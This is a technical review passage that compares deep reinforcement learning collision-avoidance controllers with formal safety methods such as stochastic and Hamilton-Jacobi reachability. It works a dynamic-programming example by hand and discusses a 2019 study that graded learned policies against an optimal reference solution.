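# Benchmarking deep reinforcement learning controllers against methods with formal safety guarantees: collision avoidance

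## Learned controllers, formal guarantees and the problem of comparing them

Collision avoidance is the task of getting a robot, car, ship or aircraft to its destination without touching anything on the way. It becomes hard when the obstacles move independently, as pedestrians and other vehicles do. Engineers solve it with a *policy*, or controller, which maps what the robot observes to its next action. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network learns the policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In formal methods, engineers write a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings and prove something about the collisions that can happen in that model. A benchmark of the two approaches therefore has to compare the learned policy's test results with a proof about a model.

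A robot that hasn't hit anything can already be unable to avoid a collision. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) illustrates this with the simplest case, a robot heading for a wall at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $u$. The robot needs a distance of $v^2/(2u)$ to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, that distance is 2 metres, so a robot 1 metre from the wall will hit it even at full braking. The *safe set* contains only the states from which some policy can avoid collision under the model's assumptions, so it is smaller than the set of collision-free states.

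Moving obstacles make safety harder to guarantee, because they may hit a robot even after it has stopped. Kim points out that any safety argument must then assume a limit on the obstacles' speed and enough control for the robot to get out of the way. *Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites Canny and Reif's 1987 result that steering a robot in the plane among polygons moving at constant velocity is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

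### How deep reinforcement learning trains a policy

In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026) built a simple task in which a point crosses a 100 by 50 rectangle at one unit per time step. It moves among up to a dozen rotating "sprinklers", each sweeping a wedge-shaped forbidden zone around itself. The *state* is everything that determines what can happen next: the point's position and heading, and the angle and turning speed of every sprinkler. The *observation* is what the policy receives, here two small images centred on the point at different scales. An *action* is one of seven changes of heading, from 45 degrees one way to 45 degrees the other. The *reward* is a number that the simulator returns after each step. Reaching the goal adds 25, progress towards it adds 0.005, and entering a narrow margin around a sprinkler's wedge subtracts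 0.25. Colliding or leaving the rectangle subtracts 2 and ends the run.

An observation can leave out parts of the state that matter for safety. For example, a single image shows where an obstacle is, but generally not how fast it is moving. *Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares algorithms with and without recurrent layers, which give the network a form of memory, to test whether a policy can recover the missing velocities from a series of positions.

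Theorists describe the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process: states, actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, a reward $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the runs that $\pi$ can produce. Most current methods for control use two networks. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts the future reward. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the update makes the actor likelier to repeat it in similar situations; when it turns out worse, less likely. Iceland and colleagues used a common algorithm of this type, proximal policy optimization (PPO),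 for 120 million steps on the basic task and another 80 million for each harder version. At no point does anyone have to write down how the sprinklers move in a form the network can use.

That objective sets no limit on collisions. Consider the sprinkler rewards without the small terms or discounting, with a timeout scored as zero. A policy that crashes once in 100 runs and otherwise arrives averages 24.73. A more cautious policy that never crashes but times out twice in 100 runs averages 24.50, so the objective ranks the policy that crashes higher. A collision penalty above 25 would reverse the order of this pair, but it would only change how many arrivals offset a crash, and other pairs would still be ranked in the wrong order.

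With rewards this simple, an average known to be exactly 24.73 would mean a crash rate of at most 1%. But the average can only be estimated from a finite number of runs. It is also taken over the *start distribution*, the rule by which a benchmark draws initial positions and speeds, so a controller with a 1% crash rate overall could still crash every time from one in every hundred starts.

The choice of reward weights has large effects. When Iceland and colleagues cut the reward for arriving from 25 to 5 and raised the reward for progress from 0.005 to 0.1, paths shortened from 135 steps to 127 and the success rate fell from 85% to 75%. Some researchers take safety out of the reward and put a separate limit on the expected sum of safety violations, a set-up called a constrained Markov decision process. This helps to separate the two goals, but the limit still applies to an average. *A Decade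 of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), therefore lists "none intrinsic" for model-free RL (RL that builds no model of the dynamics) in its table of closed-loop guarantees.

A policy can also encounter conditions that its training did not cover. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) trained a simulated racing car on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then ran it on three tracks with sharper corners, some of them to the right. It crashed in 45 of 60 laps.

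### What a guarantee consists of

A *formal guarantee* is a proved statement that collisions are impossible, or that their probability is at most some bound. A typical guarantee might be that a robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared, starting anywhere in a set S among pedestrians who never exceed 1.5 metres per second, will touch nobody for the next ten seconds. This statement includes a model, a range of allowed disturbances, a set of start states, a claim and a time horizon. Changing any of them produces a different statement, which may be false.

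The model covers the robot's dynamics and the limits of its motors and brakes. It can be much simpler than reality if it is conformant, the term used in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) for a model that allows everything the real system can do. If the real system can do something the model does not allow, there is *model mismatch*, and the proof no longer applies. Borquez and Fisac tested the effect of model mismatch on a racing car. They first added a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and changes any that fail the check, and crashes fell from 45 to none. They then lowered the tyre friction from 1.05, the value in the filter's model, to 0.6. With a permissive filter setting, the car now crashed in 10 of 60 laps. With a cautious setting, it still completed all 60, but this was a test result that no theorem guaranteed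 at the lower friction.

Disturbances are anything the model does not specify, such as gusts of wind or how the obstacles move. If they stay within a known limit, a proof can cover the worst case, but the guarantee depends on that limit being correct. If they are random and unbounded, a proof can at most give the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps, as *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes.

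Start states deserve more attention than they get. Kim gives the deliberately absurd example of a robot that starts at a wall and moves into it at the speed of light. No braking could prevent the collision, but a theorem that assumes a safe controller exists would imply that the robot is safe. A guarantee has to exclude such start states explicitly.

A guarantee over a finite horizon does not rule out a collision just after the horizon ends. The robot from the braking example, at 2 metres per second and 1.9 metres from the wall, satisfies a one-second guarantee but hits the wall about half a second after the guarantee ends. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) addresses this for methods whose emergency plan is to brake by requiring the horizon to exceed the stopping time under maximum braking.

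A formal safety guarantee may not rule out every collision. In traffic, a careless driver can hit a car that has no way to avoid the collision. According to Krasowski and colleagues, practitioners therefore often guarantee only "legal" or "passive" safety, which allows for unavoidable collisions caused by others. A benchmark that counts every contact will then include collisions that the guarantee did not rule out.

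Guarantees also differ in strength. A hard guarantee holds for every allowed disturbance. A probabilistic guarantee gives a proved figure for the chance of collision, but that figure depends on the probability model being right. A statistical bound comes from running the system and needs no model of the dynamics. If a policy completes $N$ independent runs without a collision, its collision probability is below roughly $3/N$ with 95% confidence, as long as the conditions stay those of the test. As Kim warns, a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next one, so a clean record is not a proof. But a million clean runs do support a bound of about three in a million for the start distribution they came from, which is better evidence of safety than an unverified theorem about the wrong model.

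### The main formal methods

*Reachability analysis* works backwards from collisions to the states that lead to them. Its Hamilton-Jacobi form assumes the worst-case disturbance. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) defines the resulting set as the states from which the disturbance can force a collision within the horizon whatever the robot does. *Stochastic reachability* replaces the worst-case disturbance with random motion and computes the highest achievable probability of avoiding collision. Both need the dynamics, the limits on the robot's actions, the set of collision states, and either a bound on the disturbances or their probabilities. They give, up to numerical error, the best result that any policy could achieve in the model.

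A *control barrier function* gives each state $x$ a safety margin $b(x)$, which is positive inside a chosen set and zero at its edge. The controller may take only actions that do not reduce the margin too fast. One common version requires $b(x_{k+1}) - b(x_k) \ge -\gamma\, b(x_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is now the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. The cautious racing filter above allowed 8% per step and the permissive one 55%. The method needs the dynamics, the actuators' true limits, and a proof that an acceptable action exists everywhere in the set. People often skip the proof, and Kim calls a function without it only a candidate. The most popular candidate, distance to the obstacle, fails for any robot that cannot stop instantly.

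*Predictive safety filters* plan an escape at every step. They allow an action if the robot could afterwards follow a backup trajectory into a terminal set where it can remain safe indefinitely. The designer must supply the dynamics, the terminal set and a planning horizon, and related designs also require a fixed backup policy. These filters tend to be cautious. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) say in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that much of this caution arises because backup-type filters often judge safety by the escape manoeuvre, so they may override a policy that would have stayed safe without intervention.

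Reachability and barrier functions can also serve as safety filters, and provably safe RL builds such checks into training. *Verification of a trained network* attempts to prove properties of the policy without changing it. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes tools such as Verisig and NNV, which compute the range of actions a network can produce for a whole set of inputs, pass that range through a model of the environment, and repeat this at each time step. They need the finished network, the environment model and the set of starting states. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study in drug delivery, notes that approximation errors compound from step to step, which confines these tools to finite horizons.

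### Why the comparison is difficult

All of these methods need prior knowledge for their proofs, and exact reachability is also limited by computing time, because its grid over the state space grows exponentially with the number of variables. On a workstation graphics card, Weekly and Bayen's solver handles a four-variable problem in 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable and in 220 milliseconds with 51. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, put the practical limit of grid methods at six variables. A robot and five pedestrians on a flat floor need 24, two for position and two for velocity each. At 31 points per variable, the full grid would have about $6 \times 10^{35}$ points, and relative coordinates would remove only a few of the variables.

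A learned policy can run at that scale. In the sprinkler task, it picked each action in under 3 milliseconds. How its success rate compared with that of search planners depended on whether the sprinklers' motion was predictable. When the sprinklers turned at a fixed, known rate, the classical search algorithm A* succeeded in all 1,000 runs that Iceland and colleagues tried, after an average of 39 seconds of planning, while the learned policy succeeded in 85.3%. When the turning speeds varied at random, the policy succeeded in 76.3% of runs and the best search planner, which had one second to plan before each decision, in 75.6%. That gap is well within the noise of 1,000 runs, and neither figure comes with a bound on collisions.

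Neural networks can also approximate the reachability computation. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. The approximation loses the formal guarantee, however, because an error can produce a *missed danger*, an unsafe state that the network classifies as safe. Jang and Xiao designed their training so that errors fall on the cautious side, but even they do not claim the underlying theorem for the trained network. They could look for missed dangers directly in tests on a car with three state variables, because they could compute its true safe set on a grid. They could not do this for a quadrotor with ten, so they substituted the set of states from which at least one of about a thousand sampled control sequences avoided every obstacle. Any benchmark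 of this kind will meet the same problem, since the true safe set can be computed for small problems, where a formal method could be used anyway, but not for the large ones that make deep RL attractive.

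## Computing the best achievable safety

For a small enough model, dynamic programming can find the lowest collision probability that any policy could achieve. The calculation starts at the last time step, where the answer is obvious, and works backwards to the first. The controllers in a benchmark are compared with this *reference solution*. Without it, a collision rate of 5% is hard to judge, because the best possible controller might have collided in 5% of the same runs or in none of them.

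### When obstacles move at random

Suppose a robot faces one obstacle whose speed changes at random. Let $x$ be the state, here the robot's position relative to the obstacle, and let $u$ be the robot's action. The obstacle moves by $w$ with probability $p(w)$, and $f(x,u,w)$ is the resulting state. The indicator $1_K(x)$ equals 1 if the robot and the obstacle are apart and 0 if they touch. $V_n(x)$ is the highest achievable probability of avoiding collision from step $n$ to the last step, $N$.

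At the last step nothing more can happen, so a robot that is not in collision has survived:

$$V_N(x)=1_K(x).$$

At any earlier step, an action can lead to several next states, and the previous round of the calculation has already found the chance of survival from each. Their average, weighted by probability, is the action's expected next value. The robot should take the action for which this is highest:

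$$V_n(x)=1_K(x)\,\max_{u}\sum_{w}p(w)\,V_{n+1}\big(f(x,u,w)\big).$$

The factor $1_K(x)$ sets the value to 0 in a collision, so a robot can't pass through an obstacle and still count as safe. After $N$ rounds, $1-V_0(x)$ is the lowest achievable collision probability from start state $x$, and the maximising actions form a policy that achieves it. Garg, Chiang and colleagues used this recursion to grade deep RL policies in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies to Formal Methods*.

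No policy can do better in the model, because whatever the robot does at step $n$, its chance of survival afterwards is at most $V_{n+1}$, and the maximum already covers every action it could take. This argument only works if the state contains everything that affects the obstacle's next move. For example, if an obstacle speeds up gradually, the state has to include its current speed. The recursion also assumes that the robot knows the state exactly, so a policy that relies on sensors may be unable to match the result.

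### An example worked by hand

In one of their tests, Garg and colleagues chose the obstacle's speed at random every 0.2 seconds. The speed was 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 metres per second, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so the obstacle advanced 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 metres in each 0.2-second step. Such an obstacle might, for example, start 1.15 metres from a robot and head straight for it. At each step the robot can either stay put or sidestep, and it needs two sidesteps to get out of the way. The obstacle hits the robot if the gap closes before the robot finishes the second sidestep.

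The table shows what can happen in the first step, and the robot's best chance of survival from then on.

| Obstacle's first advance | Probability | Gap left | Chance of survival if the robot sidestepped | Chance of survival if it hesitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.2 | 0.85 m | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 m | 0.3 | 0.65 m | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.45 m | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 m | 0.3 | 0.25 m | 0 | 0 |

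In the first row, a robot that has already sidestepped once needs one more step. With 0.85 metres left, it survives any advance except 0.9 metres, so it survives with probability 0.7. A robot that hesitated still needs two steps, so it survives only if the next two advances total less than 0.85 metres, which has probability 0.16.

Weighting each row by its probability gives the value of each first action. Sidestepping at once gives $0.2\times0.7+0.3\times0.5+0.2\times0.2=0.33$. Hesitating for one step gives $0.2\times0.16+0.3\times0.04=0.044$. The best policy therefore sidesteps at once, and it still collides with probability 0.67, the lowest achievable probability. The policy that hesitates collides with probability 0.956, so its *excess collision probability*, the amount above this minimum, is 0.286.

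Counting only collisions would make both policies look unsafe, although one of them is optimal. Which collisions are unavoidable depends on the model. If the robot could also back away, the lowest achievable collision probability might fall below 0.67. It couldn't rise, because the robot could always ignore the extra option.

### When an opponent replaces chance

The worst-case version drops the probabilities and assumes that an opponent chooses the obstacle's movement. It also replaces the yes-or-no indicator with a safety margin $g(x)$, usually the distance to the nearest collision state, which is zero or negative in a collision. In discrete time, with $d$ for the opponent's choice and $K$ for the last step, Feng and Sahin write the recursion as

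$$V_K(x)=g(x),\qquad V_k(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d}V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

The value is now the smallest margin the robot will have over the rest of the run if both sides play perfectly. If the value is positive, the robot can avoid collision whatever the opponent does.

In the worst case, the opponent in the example advances 0.9 metres every time and covers 1.8 metres in two steps, so every gap up to 1.8 metres is unsafe. With random speeds, a robot that sidesteps at once from 1.75 metres survives with probability 0.91, because only two advances of 0.9 metres in a row can reach it. The worst-case calculation puts this state in the same class as the one at 1.15 metres, where the survival probability is 0.33. Grading collision rates among randomly moving obstacles therefore requires the stochastic version. The advantage of the worst-case version is that it requires only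 the obstacle's top speed, so nobody has to guess the probabilities.

Most of the literature works in continuous time. Over a short time $\delta$, the state moves by $\delta f(x,u,d)$, so the next value is roughly $V+\delta\,(\partial V/\partial t+\nabla V\cdot f)$, where $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which the value rises fastest. Putting this into the recursion, subtracting $V$ from both sides and letting $\delta$ shrink gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

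$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{d}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d),\ \ g(x)-V\Big\}=0,$$

with $V=g$ at the end of the horizon. The robot steers towards higher values and the opponent towards lower ones. The term $g(x)-V$ keeps the value from exceeding the present margin, so it does the same job as the indicator in the stochastic recursion.

In both worst-case formulas, the opponent chooses after seeing the robot's action. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, deliberately gave the opponent this advantage so that any resulting error would make the unsafe set too large. They also warn that this worst-case approach can be too pessimistic about quantities that are unknown but constant. For example, if tyre friction is uncertain, the opponent can change it from one instant to the next,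 which does not happen on a real road.

The theory has needed corrections. Mitchell and colleagues report that one of their earlier formulations was unsound for some nonconvex problems. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the usual rule for determining the unsafe set from the value function needs an extra condition. In the paper's counterexample, the opponent can push with strength $-1$ or $+1$ but nothing in between. It can bring the system as close as it likes to a collision but cannot force one, so the value is zero and the usual rule wrongly classifies the state as unsafe.

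An obstacle with four possible speeds has the same kind of gaps between its options. But only states with a value of exactly zero are in doubt, and counting those as unsafe is conservative. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about these gaps for now.

### Why the cost grows so fast

Both calculations need a value for every state, but there are infinitely many states because positions and speeds vary continuously. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, a 2022 paper, lists several approximations, the most direct of which is a grid. With 100 points per variable, a grid needs 10,000 points for two variables, a million for three and a trillion for six.

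The work at each grid point can also grow with the number of obstacles. The robot that Garg and colleagues simulated could move in 36 directions or stand still, and its obstacle had four possible speeds, so the stochastic recursion looks up 148 next states per grid point in every round. Five such obstacles would have $4^5=1{,}024$ combinations of speeds, which would raise the number of look-ups to 37,888 per point, and the grid would be far larger.

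Faster computers help little because, at 100 points per variable, a machine must be 100 times as fast to handle one more variable. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three variables interactively, and they called four or five "slow but feasible". In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) gave five as the limit for direct use and noted that attempts at seven had used very coarse grids, where numerical errors quickly built up. Jang and Xiao gave a limit of six in 2026, only one more than Mitchell and colleagues had found feasible two decades earlier.

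### Ways round the limit

The easiest remedy is to describe the problem with fewer variables. For example, describing the positions and headings of two aircraft takes six variables if both fly at the same altitude and constant speed, with limited turn rates. But whether they collide depends only on where the second aircraft is as seen from the first and on the angle between their headings, so three variables are enough.

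This problem is known as Air3D. One aircraft, the evader, tries to avoid a collision and the other, the pursuer, tries to cause one. Let $a$ be the pursuer's distance ahead of the evader, $b$ its distance to the evader's left, and $\psi$ the angle between their headings. In the version that Bansal and Tomlin used, both aircraft fly at the same speed $v$, and the three variables change at the rates

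$$\dot a=v(\cos\psi-1)+\omega_e b,\qquad \dot b=v\sin\psi-\omega_e a,\qquad \dot\psi=\omega_p-\omega_e,$$

where $\omega_e$ is the turn rate that the evader chooses and $\omega_p$ the one that the pursuer chooses. A collision occurs when the distance between them falls to a set radius. They set the speed to 0.75 metres per second, the highest turn rate to 3 radians per second and the radius to 0.25 metres.

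Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, proposed Air3D as a benchmark because its unsafe set can be determined without a grid. When the two vehicles are identical, explicit formulas give most points on the set's boundary, and the few others come from solving a pair of trigonometric equations numerically. The set is also difficult enough to be a meaningful test, since it is nonconvex and its surface has sharp edges.

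Air6D is the same game with all six original variables. Solving it directly on a grid is impractical, because 81 points per variable would give about $2.8\times10^{11}$ points, and storing one four-byte number at each would take over a terabyte. But one can convert a six-variable state to the three relative variables and look up the answer in the three-variable solution. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) did this in *ConDR* for 395,678 sampled states to check neural approximations.

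Air6D is easier than its six dimensions suggest. Bansal and Tomlin point out that the underlying value function is as complex as before, since the extra variables add nothing to the geometry. A method that does well on it can handle redundant variables but may still fail on a problem that requires six.

Relative coordinates also stop working when absolute position matters, for instance because there is a wall or a goal. Some larger systems can instead be split into parts. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that splits certain systems exactly, even if the parts share variables or controls, and reports results for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. Feng and Sahin could check their neural method on systems with 40 and 80 variables because those systems can also be split. If no exact split exists, treating some variables as disturbances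 gives an approximate answer whose error is in a known direction.

Analyzing a crowd as separate pairs is unsafe. Bansal and Tomlin studied one pursuer and two evaders, and found states in which each pair looks safe on its own but the pursuer can force the evaders into each other. Similarly, a robot might avoid one pedestrian by moving into the path of another.

For independent obstacles that move at random, the pairwise calculation still gives a lower bound on the unavoidable collision probability. A robot can't be more likely to avoid all the obstacles than to avoid the most dangerous one alone, so the probability for the whole crowd is at least the largest pairwise value, though it may be much higher.

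Another approach is to restrict the controller. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a quadcopter, described by 12 variables, that had to reach a target within 100 seconds without hitting a wall while random disturbances pushed it sideways. A conventional tracking controller brought it to a level hover every 2.5 seconds. Only its two horizontal coordinates could differ between these hovers, so dynamic programming on a two-dimensional grid could choose each next command from 100 options.

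This makes the calculation feasible, but the result is the best success rate only among policies that stop every 2.5 seconds and choose from those 100 commands. It is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable success rate, and a deep RL policy without these restrictions could legitimately beat it.

### Grid error

A grid treats nearby states as identical or interpolates between them, and the hand-worked example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a coarse grid treats every gap between 1.1 and 1.4 metres as 1.25 metres. From 1.25 metres, two advances that total 1.2 metres no longer reach the robot, and its best chance of survival is 0.57. The grid would also give 0.57 at 1.15 metres, where the true value is 0.33. A perfect policy starting there would appear to have an excess collision probability of 0.24, nearly as much as the hesitating policy really has.

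The obvious check is to refine the grid until the answer stops changing. This takes much more computation, because halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by eight in three dimensions and by 64 in six, and many solvers must also take shorter time steps. A coarse grid causes less error for the worst-case equation than in the example, because the equation's solution is continuous and a good solver can place the boundary more precisely than the grid spacing. Sharp edges are harder to compute accurately. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, tested a solver on two- and three-dimensional problems with such edges, using problems with exact solutions so that he could measure the error.

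A designer can also ensure that the error is in a known direction. Schmid and colleagues divided the floor into squares 10 centimetres across. They shrank the safe area and the target by a margin, and whenever the quadcopter reached a square, they used the worst value in the neighbourhood. They proved that the computed success probability never exceeds the true one. This bound can be very loose, though. On a zigzag course with narrow passages, it was 0.003, while the quadcopter succeeded in 44 of 100 simulated flights.

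A one-sided bound is enough for a certificate, as *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains for approximations to the value function. Measuring how close a controller comes to the best achievable safety also requires a bound on the other side. For example, if we know only that the best policy succeeds at least 0.3% of the time, we can't tell how far a policy with a 44% success rate falls short of it.

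### Why a neural approximation is not a reference solution

Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. The network is trained without solved examples. Each training step samples random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the discrepancy. Training begins at the final time, where the value must equal the known margin $g$, and gradually extends to earlier times. The equation involves the value function's slope as well as the value itself, so the network uses sine activation functions, which represent slopes better than the usual ones.

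DeepReach came close to the known answer on Air3D. But Givens and colleagues point out that a network of this kind gives the exact value function only if the discrepancy is zero everywhere, which never happens in practice. The original training also penalises errors in both directions equally, so it does nothing to make missed dangers rarer than overly cautious errors.

One could try to correct for the error. Givens and colleagues prove that if the network's value never exceeds $g$, equals $g$ at the final time, and violates the equation in the dangerous direction by at most $\delta$, then the value is too high by at most $\delta T$ over a horizon $T$. If every state with a value up to $\delta T$ were then treated as unsafe, no unsafe state would be classified as safe.

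$\delta$ must hold at every state, but testing covers only a sample. Testing 200,000 sampled points gave a $\delta$ that holds for 99% of the sampled space, with 99.9% confidence. The other 1% could still contain missed dangers. If a benchmark used such a network as its reference, there would be no way to determine whether a disagreement came from an error in the policy or in the network.

### Checking the reference solution

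A computed solution can be wrong even when a theorem supports it. Schmid and colleagues compared their computed lower bounds on the probability of success with 100 simulated flights in each of five scenarios. Their theorem implies that the true probability is at least the bound, but the simulated success rate was higher than the bound in only three scenarios and lower in the other two. In the simplest scenario, the bound was 0.995 but only 91 flights succeeded, and in another, the bound was 0.72 but 59 succeeded.

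The researchers attribute this to statistical error, which they say their work does not address. The theorem assumes that the probabilities of moving from one square to another are known exactly, but the researchers estimated them from 200 simulated trajectories per command. They also note that 100 flights give only a rough success rate.

The small number of flights can't be the main reason in the simplest scenario. If the true success probability were 0.995, nine or more failures in 100 flights would occur only a few times in a billion. Errors in the estimated probabilities are a more likely cause. If a command leads to a crash 1% of the time, there is about a 13% chance that 200 trajectories will contain no crash. A 1% risk at each of the 40 decisions in a flight would give a 33% chance of crashing. Because dynamic programming picks whichever of 100 commands looks best at every step, it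 tends to favour those whose samples happened to miss the crashes.

A benchmark can avoid this source of error by using obstacles whose probabilities are written into the model, like the four speeds in the example. It should still run the reference policy many times in the same simulator as the other controllers, from the same start states. If the policy survives less often than calculated, by more than chance can explain, then the calculated best is too high and every controller will look worse than it is. Running the solver first on Air3D, a game with a known solution, helps separate programming mistakes from problems with the model. Mitchell and colleagues validated their own solver on this game.

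None of these tests would detect that the calculation had left out a useful action, because the reference policy would still perform exactly as predicted even though a better policy existed. The omission might become apparent only when a controller beats the supposed optimum by more than sampling noise, in which case the reference solution needs correcting.

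## The 2019 comparison with stochastic reachability

Garg and colleagues, at the University of New Mexico and Google, wanted to know how far a deep RL policy falls short of the best possible one. Until then, researchers had usually compared learned policies with traditional planners, other RL algorithms or humans. Garg and colleagues argued that these comparisons may not be enough when obstacles move, because collisions often have severe consequences.

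The comparison used policies trained among 50 obstacles. Because stochastic reachability can handle only small problems, these policies were compared with the optimum for a single obstacle. The results were presented at IROS, a robotics conference, in November 2019.

### Training and the survival test

The simulated robot was a point that could move in any direction at up to 1 metre per second. It moved in a 50-metre square among 50 discs, each half a metre in radius, which travelled in straight lines and reappeared on the opposite side when they left the square. In one version the discs always moved at 2.5 metres per second. In the other, each disc drew its speed at every 0.2-second step from the four speeds in the earlier worked example, for an average of 3.1 metres per second. The robot was slower than the obstacles in both versions, so it could move out of their way but not outrun them.

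The robot sensed its surroundings with a simulated LiDAR, a laser range sensor, with 72 beams and a range of 5 metres. One scan doesn't show movement, so the policy received the latest five. The robot had no destination. It received a reward of 0.25 for every step without a collision and a penalty of 5 for a collision, which ended the run. This makes the test a cleaner measure of collision avoidance, because the policy had no reason to risk a collision to make faster progress.

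Garg and colleagues trained their networks with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced. A3C runs many copies of the simulator in parallel, here 32, and uses the experience from all of them to update one actor and one critic. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 32 neurons.

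The survival rate was the share of 20-second runs without a collision. It rose and fell during training, so the researchers kept the policy with the highest rate for each type of obstacle. These policies survived 95% of runs with fixed obstacle speeds and 80% with random speeds. In the same environment, a planner called APF-SR survived 82% and 65%, respectively.

APF-SR stands for artificial potential field with stochastic reachable sets. *Hybrid Dynamic Moving Obstacle Avoidance Using a Stochastic Reachable Set-Based Potential Field* (Malone, Chiang and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full. It starts with the stochastic recursion for one robot and one obstacle, which gives a collision probability for every relative position. The planner treats these probabilities as the heights of a hill around the obstacle and smooths the hill so that it has a usable slope everywhere. As the robot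 moves, the planner adds up the downhill directions from all obstacles within 3 metres, adds a weak pull towards the goal if there is one, and sends the robot in the resulting direction. Because the planner looks up stored hills, each decision took only 0.13 milliseconds even with 900 obstacles.

The planner loses the guarantee of the calculation it is built on. Two obstacles can push the robot in opposite directions, and the hills contain no information about what happens when both are close. Malone and colleagues state that they can guarantee nothing when more than one obstacle is nearby, and most of APF-SR's collisions in their tests happened in such situations. Even with one obstacle, moving downhill isn't necessarily the optimal action. Because APF-SR is a heuristic that uses reachability, outperforming it is little evidence of how a controller would compare with reachability itself.

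The 2019 test may also not have shown APF-SR at its best. Malone and colleagues had tested it with a robot that moved at 0.36 metres per second among obstacles that averaged about the same speed. In the 2019 test, the randomly moving obstacles were on average three times as fast as the robot. An obstacle at the earlier top speed of 0.7 metres per second takes more than four seconds to cover the planner's 3-metre reaction distance, but one at 4.5 metres per second takes two-thirds of a second. The success rate in the earlier tests also depended heavily on the smoothing width. It was 35% at 5 centimetres, 95% at 15 and 86% at 45. Garg and colleagues do not report which settings they used or whether they adjusted them for the faster obstacles.

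On the other hand, APF-SR had access to the obstacles' positions and how they moved, while the learned policy had only its LiDAR scans. This makes the policy's leads of 13 and 15 percentage points impressive, though choosing the best policy by its survival rate probably inflated them. If 20 versions of a policy all had a true survival rate of 75% and each was scored on 100 runs, the best score would average about 83% by chance. The paper doesn't report the number of runs behind the survival rates, so the size of this effect is unknown. Testing the chosen policy on new runs would have removed this bias.

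### The critic's map of danger

For the one-obstacle test, Garg and colleagues first compared the critic with the reference solution, which gives the lowest achievable collision probability at each position around the obstacle. Because reward in this task depends only on how long the robot survives, they rescaled the critic's output to lie between 0 and 1 and read it as a collision probability.

The mean squared error changed in a similar way during training for both types of obstacle. In Garg and colleagues' examples, it was 0.21 at the start, when the critic's output was essentially random, and rose to 0.63 while the robot was learning to approach the obstacle. At a second, lower peak of 0.14, the robot avoided the obstacle but did not account for the obstacle's movement. By the end of training, the error was 0.0053, and the critic's map showed danger in roughly the right places, including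 the region just ahead of the obstacle where a collision is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues suggest that practitioners could use these phases to judge whether a policy needs more training, although they saw the phases in only one reported policy for each type of obstacle.

A mean squared error of 0.0053 corresponds to a typical error of about 7 percentage points. It is small partly because most of the map is far from the obstacle, where the right answer is zero. In a square 10 metres across, roughly the area that a 5-metre LiDAR can cover, an obstacle in the middle moving at 2.5 metres per second and the region from which the robot cannot escape it would together fill about 1% of the area, by simple geometry. A critic that predicted no danger anywhere would therefore have a mean squared error of about 0.01, only twice the reported figure. The pictures are better evidence than the error,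 since they show that the critic found the dangerous region.

There is also a question about what the rescaled number means. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor and $T$ the number of safe steps before a collision. With the rewards above, a run that ends in a collision has the discounted total

$$0.25\,(1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1})-5\gamma^{T}=M-(M+5)\,\gamma^{T},\qquad M=\frac{0.25}{1-\gamma}.$$

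$M$ is the total for a robot that never collides. If $V$ is the expected total, then

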